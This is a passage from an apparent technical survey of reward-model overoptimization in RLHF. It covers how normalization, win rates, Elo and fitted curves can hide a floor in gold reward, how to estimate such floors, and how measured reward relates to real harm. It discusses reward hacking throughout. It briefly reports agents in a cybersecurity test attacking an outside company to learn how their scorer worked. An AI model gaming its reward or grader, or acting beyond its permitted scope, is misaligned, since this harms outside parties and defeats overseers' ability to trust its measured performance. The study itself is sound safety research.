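Subtracting a constant from every gold score, or dividing every score by a constant, moves a floor but can't create or remove one. Win rates, ranks and clipping squeeze very low scores together, so a curve can look flat while gold reward is still falling. They also reduce the effect of a few very bad answers on the average, so the same policy can look better than the base policy on one scale and worse on another.

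### Shifting and rescaling

Gao and colleagues centered all scores on the base policy's average and set the gold variance to 1. They also rescaled the proxies' scores, which were miscalibrated because the training labels did not reflect how confident the gold model was. They made all these changes after the experiments. Making them earlier would not have changed which answers best-of-n picked, and they expected almost no effect on RL because their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss. They later decided that one of the steps had been unnecessary.

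If the base policy's raw gold scores have mean m and standard deviation s, a raw score r is plotted as (r − m)/s. With a raw floor of −10, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the floor on the plot is (−10 − 3)/2 = −6.5. If the standard deviation were 1, the plotted floor would be −13, even though the gold model hasn't changed. A lower sampling temperature could reduce the standard deviation in this way, because it makes a policy's answers more alike.

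Dividing gold reward by s divides both α and β by s, so the best-of-n curve still peaks at d = α/(2β), and any flat stretch begins at the same d. The ratio of the floor's depth to the peak's height also stays the same. If the raw peak in the example is 5, two points above the base policy, the floor is 6.5 peak heights below the starting level for either value of s. This ratio is therefore safer to compare across papers than a depth in standard deviations.

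Centering can also make identical end levels look different. Suppose a small and a large policy start from raw averages of 3 and 4, and both end up writing the same text, which has a raw score of −5. If a researcher centers each curve on its own base policy and divides by 2, the small policy ends at −4 and the large one at −4.5. Gao and colleagues published their RL comparison of two policy sizes both with and without shifting the curves to start at zero. The unshifted version is the right one for comparing end levels.

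Readers also need s to convert gold reward into odds, because the Bradley–Terry formula applies to differences in raw scores, if the gold model is calibrated. If s = 2, a fall of 4 on the normalized scale is a fall of 8 on the logit scale, so the win rate against an average base answer is 0.03%. Putting −4 into the formula would wrongly give 1.8%.

This assumes that every checkpoint is centered and scaled with the same constants. Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean would produce a flat line at zero, whether the answers got better or worse.

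Dividing each prompt's scores by that prompt's own standard deviation is also risky. Suppose gold reward rises by 0.5 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 and falls by 2 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 4. The raw average falls by 0.75, but the standardized average rises by 0.25. Both averages are flat once gold reward has levelled off on every prompt, but before then they can move in opposite directions. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's own average but dividing by one fixed standard deviation, so their curve is the raw average, shifted and rescaled.

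Correcting for answer length can also change the shape of the tail. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) standardizes rewards and lengths within each prompt, using the reference policy's answers. It then estimates how reward depends on length for each trained model, removes that effect, and converts the result back to the original scale. Suppose the correction subtracts 0.3 standard deviations of reward for each standard deviation of extra length. If gold reward stays at −4 while answers grow from 5 to 10 standard deviations above the usual length, the corrected score falls from −5.5 to −7. The corrected curve keeps falling after the gold curve levels off, and can go below the gold model's lowest score.

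### Scales that squeeze low scores together

A sigmoid can make a steadily falling gold score look as if it has reached a floor. The table shows an answer's win rate against an opponent whose gold score is 0, and the expected number of wins in 256 comparisons.

| Gold reward (logits) | Win rate | Expected wins in 256 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 31 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.6 |
| −8 | 0.034% | 0.09 |
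| −16 | 0.00001% | 0.00003 |

A fall from −2 to −4 lowers the win rate by 10 percentage points. A fall from −8 to −16 is four times as large but lowers the win rate by only 0.03 points. With 256 comparisons, policies at −8 and −16 would both usually have no wins.

Ranks have a similar limit. Each gold score can be replaced with its rank among 8,192 answers from the base policy, the pool size that Aouad and colleagues used. If scores are normally distributed, such a pool contains on average about 11 answers below −3 but only 0.26 below −4. Most texts at −4, and nearly all worse ones, therefore share the lowest rank. With clipping at −5, a policy whose answers all score −6 and one whose answers all score −60 both average −5.

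In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a case where scores reached the end of a bounded scale. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with RL, using several methods meant to prevent reward hacking. A language model then judged the results by win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by absolute ratings from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench.

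| Policy | Win rate | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.563 |
| RL with unmodified reward | 0.370% | 1.925 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.000% | 1.450 |
| Reward model with a separate head for length | 0.000% | 1.356 |
| Clipped training reward | 0.000% | 1.256 |

The last three policies have the same win rate but different ratings, though differences this small could be chance. The ratings are also close to their minimum of 1. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counts as one win or loss, zero wins shows only that the true win rate is probably below about 0.4%. If all of a policy's answers had the same gold score, that would put the score at least 5.6 logits below the opponent's, but it wouldn't show how far below. Fu and colleagues' method applies a sigmoid to the training reward, which bounds the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

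### Averaging before or after the sigmoid

A policy can have a lower mean gold reward than the base policy and still win most comparisons against it. Suppose a policy's answers score −20 on 10% of prompts and +1 on the other 90%, and the opponent always scores 0, the base policy's average. The mean gold reward is

0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1,

which is worse than the base policy. The mean win rate is

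0.1 × σ(−20) + 0.9 × σ(1) ≈ 0.66,

which is better. Applying the sigmoid to the mean gold reward instead gives σ(−1.1) = 0.25. Clipping each score at −5 before averaging also changes the verdict, from −1.1 to +0.4.

This disagreement can last for much of a gold curve. If the share of prompts with an answer at −20 grows from zero, mean gold reward drops below the base policy's level once the share passes 4.8%, but the win rate stays above 50% until the share reaches 32%. Between these two points, the policy looks worse than the base policy on a plot of mean gold reward but better on a plot of win rate.

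Neither average is always the right one to use. The win rate measures how often the policy gives the better answer, while mean gold reward also counts how bad the worst answers are. But the −20 is the least reliable number in the calculation, because preference data barely constrain the scores of obviously bad texts. If that score were −6, mean gold reward would be +0.3 and both averages would show an improvement. The break-even score is −9. Whether mean gold reward falls below its starting level can therefore depend on how the gold model extrapolates to such texts.

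In this example, mean gold reward and the win rate both fall in proportion to the share of degenerate answers, and both stop falling when that share reaches 100%. The win rate appears to flatten early when answers that already lose almost every comparison keep getting worse. Plotting both scales can help explain a decline. If the win rate is flat near zero while mean gold reward falls, bad answers are probably getting worse. If both fall together, the share of bad answers may be growing.

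Elo ratings, which have no minimum, may look like a way around the problem. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion from a Bradley–Terry strength θ:

Elo = 1500 + (400/ln 10)·θ.

Converting logits to Elo ratings only shifts and rescales them. One logit is about 174 Elo points, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. But researchers estimate θ from wins and losses pooled over many prompts, so the sigmoid is applied before the averaging. The policy above wins 66% of the time, so it would be rated 114 points above its opponent, whereas converting its mean gold reward directly would put it 191 points below.

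The rating can also depend on the opponent. If the same policy plays an opponent whose answers always score −3, it wins 88% of the time. It should almost always win on the 90% of prompts where it does well, but it loses on the other 10%. An 88% win rate puts the policy 2.03 logits above that opponent, at −0.97, or about 170 Elo points below the base policy's average. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) notes more generally that when models' performance varies by category, there may be no single Bradley–Terry score that reproduces their average win probabilities.

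Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use Elo ratings to track overoptimization in creative writing. Their gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model that picks the better of two stories, so it gives no score to average directly. They trained policies on the verdicts of smaller judges and compared checkpoints every 10 steps. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that fall is 1.74 logits, so the best checkpoint would beat the last one about 85% of the time.

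Each judge's ratings form a separate scale, so a proxy rating of 800 and a gold rating of 800 don't indicate the same quality. Raychev and colleagues continued some runs past step 460 but left the later checkpoints out of these curves because they had not fitted all the ratings together. The curves therefore can't show whether the decline levelled off later. Even with a common fit, very low ratings would be imprecise. A checkpoint that won one of 1,000 comparisons would be about 1,200 points below its opponent, and one more win would raise its rating by about 120 points.

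### Formulas fitted to bounded outcomes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which fitted the RL formula to GPT-4 win rates, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It used three training methods, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

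The formula's good fit is weak evidence for its shape at the far end, because a quadratic in d fitted about as well and would fall much faster beyond the data. With 256 prompts, a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between fitted curves are hard to detect.

The paper's formula has no constant term, so taken literally it gives the untrained policy a win rate of zero. Adding a constant would fix the starting point, but the formula would still give negative win rates at larger d. The curve also gets steeper as d increases, whereas a win rate has to level off before it reaches zero.

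One remedy is to put the formula inside a sigmoid, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. For a policy that starts at 50%, the win rate would be σ(d(α − β log d)). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve falls to 0.7% at d = 21.7, where the formula inside the sigmoid equals −5. The win rate levels off at zero, but the formula inside the sigmoid still goes to minus infinity, so a good fit would not be evidence that gold reward has a floor.

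Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, also fitted the same unbounded formula to win rates, but replaced d on the horizontal axis with the reward margin, the average difference in log-probability per token between preferred and rejected answers. The margin doesn't require a reference model, but it isn't a KL divergence, so the limits on how far gold reward can fall at a given d don't apply to it. The logarithm in the formula is also undefined for negative margins.

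Work on reasoning models has used formulas with built-in limits. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the pass rate R on held-out mathematics problems as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting level, and A is the final level, which must lie between 0 and 1. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They found this curve more stable to fit than a power law. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated to 100,000. The later measurements followed the prediction closely.

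These curves only rise, and the formula can't describe a rise followed by a fall. But they show that researchers can sometimes predict the end of a bounded curve from its earlier part, at least when the training reward and the measured outcome agree closely.

Even then, the fitted limits may not be the true limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a similar sigmoid approximates average benchmark reward over a limited stretch of training. Even when the sigmoid fits the observed part of the curve well, its lower level may differ from the base model's score, and its upper level may differ from the reward that training finally approaches.

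### What to report

A paper should give the raw gold scores, or the mean and standard deviation used to normalize them. It should also identify the answers used to compute those constants, because dividing by a standard deviation taken across prompts makes every fall look smaller than dividing by one taken within prompts. With the constants, readers can undo the normalization, compare runs with different base policies, and check how far the curve is from the minimum of the gold model's scale.

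Gold and proxy rewards should be plotted as separate curves. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that the gap between them changes with the proxy's units and zero point. The gap can also hide a floor. If gold reward stays at −5 while proxy reward rises from 8 to 10, the gap grows from 13 to 15, and the damage would seem to be still increasing in a plot of the gap alone. Wahi suggests subtracting the base policy's gap to remove any initial miscalibration, but this wouldn't reveal the floor either.

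Two policies with the same mean gold score can have very different quantiles. In the example with 10% of prompts at −20, the mean is −1.1, the median is +1 and the 5th percentile is −20. A policy that scored −1.1 on every prompt would have the same mean, but all its quantiles would be −1.1. Aouad and colleagues publish histograms of raw gold scores for four prompts, but only for the base policy. The same histograms at the peak and at the end of a run would show whether all answers had become somewhat worse or a few had become much worse.

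Reporting quantiles both within and across prompts helps show whether a policy has reached its end level. A fully optimized policy that writes one text per prompt has no spread within prompts, but its scores can still vary widely from prompt to prompt. If the curve is flat but answers to the same prompt still vary a lot in gold score, the policy has probably not reached that level.

Finally, a paper should report how many outputs are degenerate, using a simple rule such as a missing answer, heavy repetition or running into the length limit, because a fall in accuracy may reflect badly formatted outputs rather than lost ability. In the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell to 7.2% as the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among properly formatted outputs, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, although only about 35 of them remained.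 On a smaller set of questions, accuracy among properly formatted outputs fell from 54.2% to 20%, with only five answers left.

Whether this run counts as a collapse depends almost entirely on how missing answers are scored. The paper also uses a signed score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale, the score for the same outputs falls from 0.10 to 0.03, a small change on a range of 2. A policy that never answered would score 0 on both measures, but 0 is the lowest possible accuracy and the middle of the signed scale.

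The length limit may also explain part of the low accuracy. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the model's 256-token limit. Average length grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to the full 256 by the end. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, where the limit could cut it off. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid answering. Evaluating the trained model again with a higher limit would help separate these explanations, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

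## Can a floor be estimated from a curve that has not reached it?

The curve alone is usually not enough to estimate a floor. If the data end soon after the peak, formulas with very different floors fit them equally well. Researchers who estimate upper limits from unfinished training curves have run into the same problem. A more direct method is to score degenerate text with the gold model and use the result as the floor, but a longer run may end in a different kind of text than the text that was scored.

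### Three ways to add a floor

None of the formulas that Gao and colleagues report trying has a floor. They looked for alternatives to their RL formula because its slope is infinite at d = 0, not because of how it behaves at large d. The form d(α − β log(1 + d)) starts with a finite slope but extrapolated substantially worse than the RL formula. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would add a third parameter. The power law d(α − βd^γ) also has three parameters, and its best fits had a small γ. This makes it almost the same as the RL formula, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d as γ goes to zero.

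The simplest way to add a floor at −F is to cut the old formula off. If g(d) stands for d(α − βd), or for the RL formula, then

R(d) = max(g(d), −F).

This has three parameters, α, β and F. It assumes that the floor has no effect until gold reward reaches it, and that the decline then stops at once. The tilted policy in the two-mode model behaves roughly like this. Averaging over prompts would round the corner unless all prompts reached their floors at the same distance.

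Another option is to pass the old formula through a sigmoid:

R(d) = 2F·σ(2g(d)/F) − F.

This formula is nearly equal to g(d) when gold reward is close to the base policy's level, and it levels off at −F far below that level. It also has three parameters. It assumes that the decline slows gradually as gold reward approaches the floor. The formula also has a ceiling at +F, and a separate ceiling would take a fourth parameter. The sigmoid here describes gold reward itself, whereas in a win-rate plot it only changes the scale.

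The third option is a mixture of ordinary and degenerate answers:

R(d) = (1 − w)·a·d − w·F, where w = 1 − e^(−(d/D)²).

Ordinary answers keep improving in proportion to d, while a growing share w of answers is degenerate and gets a gold score of −F. At d = D, 63% of answers are degenerate. The parameters are a, D and F, plus the exponent if it is fitted instead of fixed at 2. The mixture assumes that there are only two kinds of answers and that all degenerate answers get the same gold score. Its advantage is that a researcher can measure w and F from the answers instead of inferring them from the curve.

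All three formulas assume that gold reward ends at its lowest point, but it can recover after a decline, as Wahi notes, citing Khalaf and colleagues (2025).

### An example with data up to 9 nats

Suppose gold reward exactly follows the earlier best-of-n example, d − 0.25d², up to d = 3. This is 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 samples per prompt. By that point, gold reward has fallen from its peak of 1 to 0.75. The table shows the original formula and four curves with floors that also fit these data.

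| Formula | Floor | Largest error up to d = 3 | Prediction at d = 4 | At d = 6 | At d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | none | 0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −15.0 |
| Cut-off | −2 | 0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Sigmoid (α = 1.01, β = 0.2525) | −5 | 0.004 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −5.0 |
| Mixture (a = 0.93, D = 4.55) | −3 | 0.014 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −2.9 |
| Mixture (a = 0.965, D = 6.4) | −8 | 0.007 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.5 |

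No realistic experiment could distinguish these curves using data up to d = 3. If the gold scores of the selected answers have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, their average over 128 prompts, the number Aouad and colleagues used, has a standard error of 0.09. Detecting an error of 0.014 at a single point would take about 20,000 prompts. Reaching d = 4 would take 24 million samples per prompt, and even then the predictions differ by only 0.1.

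The reason is different for each formula. With the cut-off, any floor below the last data point fits perfectly. The sigmoid differs from g(d) by roughly g³/(3F²), which is only 0.013 at the peak when F = 5, and small changes in α and β can offset most of that difference. For small d, the mixture is approximately ad − (F/D²)d², so early data mainly determine the ratio F/D². Doubling the depth of the floor and making D about 1.4 times as large gives almost the same early curve.

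The original best-of-n formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, but this extended the data only from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2. All the curves in the table would have passed a similar test. Gao and colleagues also fitted their formulas to the proxy rewards, but those extrapolations to higher KL were systematically too low.

Reading the answers can tell us more than the curve does. At d = 3, the mixture with a floor of −3 implies that 35% of answers are already degenerate, while the mixture with a floor of −8 implies 20%. Among 128 answers, that is about 45 versus 25, which is easy to tell apart. If almost no answers are degenerate, neither mixture is right, however well it fits the curve. Very few answers were degenerate in the overtrained policy that Bukharin and colleagues examined, so a large degenerate share can't explain a decline there.

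Real runs often end at a similar stage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes RL with rubric rewards, where a judge checks answers against a list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72%, 44 points above the gold score, which was therefore about 28%. A drop of only about 3 points is compatible with a floor of 25% or 5%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell further, by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

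### What happened when researchers estimated ceilings

Khatri and colleagues compared two formulas on a 100,000-GPU-hour run whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65. One was the sigmoid in the logarithm of compute described earlier. The other was a power law,

R = A − k/C^B,

where C is compute, A is the ceiling, and k and B are fitted constants. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Without the data below 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 0.74. It found the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with either starting point.

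When compute is well past the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately a power law. The power law does not fit the earlier data because it has no slow start, so it models the whole curve as an approach to the ceiling.

The sigmoid's ceiling was easier to estimate than it may seem. Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out 1.0, but this probably didn't matter because the best value was well inside the range. It matters more that the pass rate was already near its fitted ceiling. With their fitted exponent of 1.70 and midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours, it had made 93% of its total predicted gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. In the example above, by contrast, gold reward has fallen by only 0.25 from its peak when the data end, which is 6% of the way to a floor of −3 and 3% of the way to a floor of −8.

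Results are less clear when training stops earlier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted two formulas to the benchmark scores of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model during its first 200 training steps: the same sigmoid, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on most benchmarks.

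The fitted ceilings were often implausible or unstable. Two of the ten reached 1, the highest value allowed. One of these fits, for a coding benchmark, put the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the compute in the data. The ceilings also changed with the choice of horizontal axis. For the model trained on mathematics and code, the ceiling on the same coding benchmark was 0.485 when the fit used GPU-hours and 0.380 when it used training steps. The paper warns that such fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

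*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) had much smoother data. It gave AI agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 long tasks and averaged the best score reached so far. Four S-shaped curves fitted these averages with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, while a straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717. The data therefore showed that progress was slowing but hardly distinguished between the four curves.

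The log-sigmoid's distance from its ceiling shrinks as a power of time, while the Weibull curve, one of the alternatives, approaches its ceiling much faster. When both are fitted to the same data from an unfinished curve, the log-sigmoid will therefore usually predict a higher ceiling.

EdgeBench prefers the log-sigmoid because it can be derived from a mechanism. The paper models each task as a network of parts in which completed parts help the agent complete neighboring ones. Progress is slow when few parts are complete, fastest in the middle, and slow again when few remain. A mechanism is a reasonable way to choose between nearly equal fits, but the accuracy of the estimated ceiling still depends on whether the mechanism is right.

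Even when a reward curve's formula is derived from theory, its limit may still have to be fitted to data. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a saturating reward curve from the training dynamics of the RL method GRPO. In the simplest case, the reward approaches its plateau exponentially, and the plateau is a stable point of the dynamics. The derivation explains the shape of the approach, and the model's equations are valid only near that point. Ghosh and colleagues still estimate the plateau's height from the reward curve in their experiments.

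### What carries over to a floor

The warning about good fits also applies here, because a formula can match every data point and still have the wrong limit, or have a limit when the real curve has none. Researchers can check an estimated floor by refitting. If it changes a lot when they drop the earliest data, replace d with training steps, or switch to another formula, the data don't determine it.

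It also helps to know whether the decline has passed its steepest point, because the curve shows no sign of slowing before then. In the example, the two mixtures are steepest near d = 4.8 and d = 6.2 (23 and 38 nats), far beyond the data. Even after the steepest point, the estimated floor depends on the choice of formula. A symmetric S-curve has completed half of its total change at its steepest point, but a Gompertz curve, another of the four that EdgeBench compared, has completed only 37%. If gold reward has fallen by 2 points by then, the total fall would be 4 points on the symmetric curve and 5.4 on the Gompertz curve.

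The sigmoid's success in predicting pass rates carries over less well to gold reward. A pass rate can't exceed 1, and many models are already within a few tenths of their ceiling. The floor of a gold reward model with a linear head could be 3 or 30 standard deviations below the base policy's average, so the scale rules out few values for the floor.

The curves also have different shapes. Pass rates in stable runs mostly rise, and EdgeBench's best score so far by definition can't fall. A gold curve rises and then falls, and only the part after the peak contains information about the floor. A formula fitted to the whole curve can have a high R² mainly because it describes the rise well.

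Training also doesn't optimize gold reward directly. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the expected reward summarizes the state of the policy, so the current reward determines how it changes next, apart from momentum and delays in updating. This assumption fails for gold reward in an overoptimization experiment. In the example, gold reward is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3, but it is rising at d = 1 and falling at d = 3. Gold reward settles only because the policy has stopped changing, whereas the proxy reward may settle at a stable point of its own dynamics.

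Finally, extrapolation assumes that the same process continues. Khatri and colleagues found that their baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers hit the length limit. A curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the instability. A gold curve would break in a similar way if optimization suddenly produced a new degenerate mode.

Even in stable runs, limits can depend on technical details. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A floor estimated for one proxy and training setup may therefore be wrong for another.

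### Scoring degenerate text directly

Instead of estimating the floor from the curve, a researcher can collect texts that the proxy scores very highly, score them with the gold model, and fix F before fitting the other parameters. The texts could come from:

- a small policy trained against the proxy without a KL penalty until its answers stop changing
- a search that replaces tokens to raise the proxy reward
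- simple templates, such as one phrase repeated up to the length limit

The prompts and length limit should match the main experiment, and the gold scores need the same centering and scaling as the curve. A text is a candidate only if its proxy reward is higher than that of the policy's answers at the end of the data. Otherwise, further optimization would not push the policy toward it. A low gold score alone is not enough, since the aim is to find the curve's end level, not the worst text.

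This is cheap compared with extending the curve. Scoring ten texts for each of 128 prompts takes only 1,280 evaluations by the gold model.

Suppose the best candidates have an average gold score of −3, which sets the floor. The cut-off formula then reaches −3 at d = 6, where the sigmoid predicts −2.3 and the mixture predicts −1.5. All three still fit the data up to d = 3 to within 0.015. By d = 10 their predictions are all between −2.9 and −3.0, whereas the curves with floors in the table ranged from −2.0 to −6.5. Fixing the floor therefore removes most of the difference in predicted final gold reward, but the curves still differ in how quickly they approach it.

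The main weakness of this method is that a longer run may end in a different degenerate mode. The riddle from the 2022 experiment shows how this can happen, although its answers are not degenerate. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 might have taken the tornado answer's gold score of −0.34 as the end level for this prompt. At n = 3,000, an answer about bore holes replaced the tornado answer. Its proxy score was only 0.004 higher, but its gold score was 0.27.

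The choice of text can change the estimate a lot. On the Llama-based reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested, random tokens scored about 15 points higher on average than answers with a shuffled vocabulary. A given proxy may not favor either kind of text, so a researcher should check the proxy reward of each before using it.

A search can also find a string so improbable that RL never reaches it. Perfect optimization would end at that string's gold score, but a real run would not. Text from a policy trained with the same RL method is probably a better guide to where a real run ends, though a small policy may settle on different text from a large one.

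Because of these problems, a range of floors reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. If several plausible modes have gold scores between −3 and −8, the researcher can fit the curve once with a floor of −3 and once with a floor of −8, then report both predictions. The candidate modes depend on the proxy, so each new proxy needs its own set. When a longer run becomes available, the researcher can compare its answers with the candidate texts to see whether the policy is moving toward one of them or toward something that nobody scored.

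## Does a floor on measured reward limit the real harm?

A floor on gold reward limits the score a network computes from a text, not the harm that can follow when a person reads the text or a computer executes it. Any limit on that harm comes from the circumstances in which people use the model, such as how much money an agent can spend, and a gold curve contains no information about such limits.

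### Scores and utility

In an overoptimization experiment, the gold score stands for utility, meaning how good or bad an answer's consequences really are. Even if a judge ranks answers perfectly by utility, its scores can hide a decline, as a win rate does. For example, if an answer with utility u gets the gold score σ(u), the gold curve looks flat while utility falls from −10 to −1,000.

A reward model trained on preferences can also rank answers in the wrong order, because it learns which answers people like when they read them. The labels rarely record what happened to people who followed the advice. Two answers that recommend different doses of a drug can read equally well and get nearly the same score, even if one of the doses would poison the reader.

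### The argument that text can do only limited harm

The argument for a limit is that a language model only outputs text and a reader can discard useless text, so the worst outcome is a small amount of wasted time.

This argument is convincing for repeated phrases and other obvious gibberish. A reader who recognizes gibberish within ten seconds loses those ten seconds whether the answer's gold score is −5 or −50, so the harm stops growing long before gold reward reaches its floor.

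Fluent harmful advice is different because readers may not recognize it as bad. Suppose a model near the peak of its gold curve gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 answers, and half of the readers who get such advice follow it. That is 50 people harmed per million answers. If further optimization reduces the model to repeated phrases, nobody follows its advice, so the number falls to zero. The first model does more harm even though its gold reward is much higher. Low scores don't guarantee harmless text either, since the training run with the reversed reward sign produced fluent text that was as offensive as possible.

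Persuasive text can influence whether people discard it. A proxy trained on human approval may favor answers that make readers more trusting, and a gold model trained on similar data may share this preference. Gold reward could then rise or stay level while more readers believe false claims. Total harm also grows with the number of readers, but the mean gold score per answer does not. If bad advice costs each reader at most $100, a million readers could lose a total of $100 million.

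An agent's output may have no reader, because software executes the text as commands. A command of a few words can delete a database, and a gold model that scores only the command's text may not give it a low score. In July 2026, hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, as the independent evaluator METR describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

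Harm may still be finite. If each text has a finite expected harm, the finite-input argument for gold scores also applies to harm, but it is just as uninformative about the size of the worst harm.

### Omitted attributes and their lower bounds

Gao and colleagues wrote about an unbounded loss of utility when they compared their setting to the theoretical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). That model describes each state of the world by L attributes that a person values. Utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. An optimizer maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

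Their Theorem 1 shows that if optimization converges to a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. If one were higher, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, raising the proxy score.

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the result can get. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds on the attributes are ignored. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must either violate C(s) ≤ 0 or bring utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits some attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that full optimization brings utility down to u or lower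 if the attribute's lower bound bₖ is less than B.

B depends on u, since a larger loss may require a lower minimum for the omitted attribute. Losses therefore become arbitrarily large only if the lower bounds are allowed to keep falling. With fixed bounds, utility can't go below U(b₁, …, b_L), its value when every attribute is at its minimum, so the loss is finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also write that the optimizer's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", but this doesn't follow from the theorem if the bounds are fixed.

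An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows the role of the bounds. The world has two attributes, x and y. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. The table extends the example to different lower bounds on y, starting from x = y = 3, where utility is 6.

| Lower bound on y | Final x | Final utility | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | +0.58 |
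| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | −101.68 |

Between the last two rows, x increases by less than 0.0001 and utility falls by 90. The optimizer makes this trade because the proxy doesn't include y.

Neth uses a lower bound of 0 and points out that optimization can even help. Starting from x = y = 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25 because y can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't establish that optimizing a proxy makes things worse than at the start.

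The compactness condition also excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If utility never falls below −5, for instance, the set of feasible states with utility of at least −5 includes every feasible state. That set extends downward without limit, so it isn't compact. But proxies can still do harm when utility has a minimum. If true utility in the example were σ(x + y), then with a lower bound of −100 it would fall from 0.998 to practically zero, almost its whole range.

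Neth proposes "Actual Balance" as a better condition. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. When the condition holds, an optimizer that converges leaves the world worse off than before. With a lower bound of 0, the start at x = y = 3 meets the condition, but the start at x = y = 2 doesn't. The condition depends only on which states are better than others, so whether it holds doesn't depend on whether the scale has a floor.

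Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example illustrates overoptimization but has a finite worst case. A content recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the lower bounds are zero or less, maximizing any increasing proxy based on two attributes sets the other two to zero, and utility ends between 10 and 14.1. Utility can't go below −20, whatever the lower bounds. Negative values also use up resources because they are squared, so the constraint doesn't meet the model's requirement that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

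### Catastrophe on a scale with a floor

Outcomes can be catastrophic even if utility itself has a floor. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and defines catastrophe by comparing two uninformed ways of acting.

There are two ways to choose a policy without information about the designer's preferences. The first also uses no information about the environment, and the best expected reward it can achieve is the *contemporary value*. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and do nothing else, good or bad. The second uses full knowledge of the environment to optimize a reward function that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The best expected reward it can achieve is the *primordial value*. For example, a superintelligent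 robot maximizing the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

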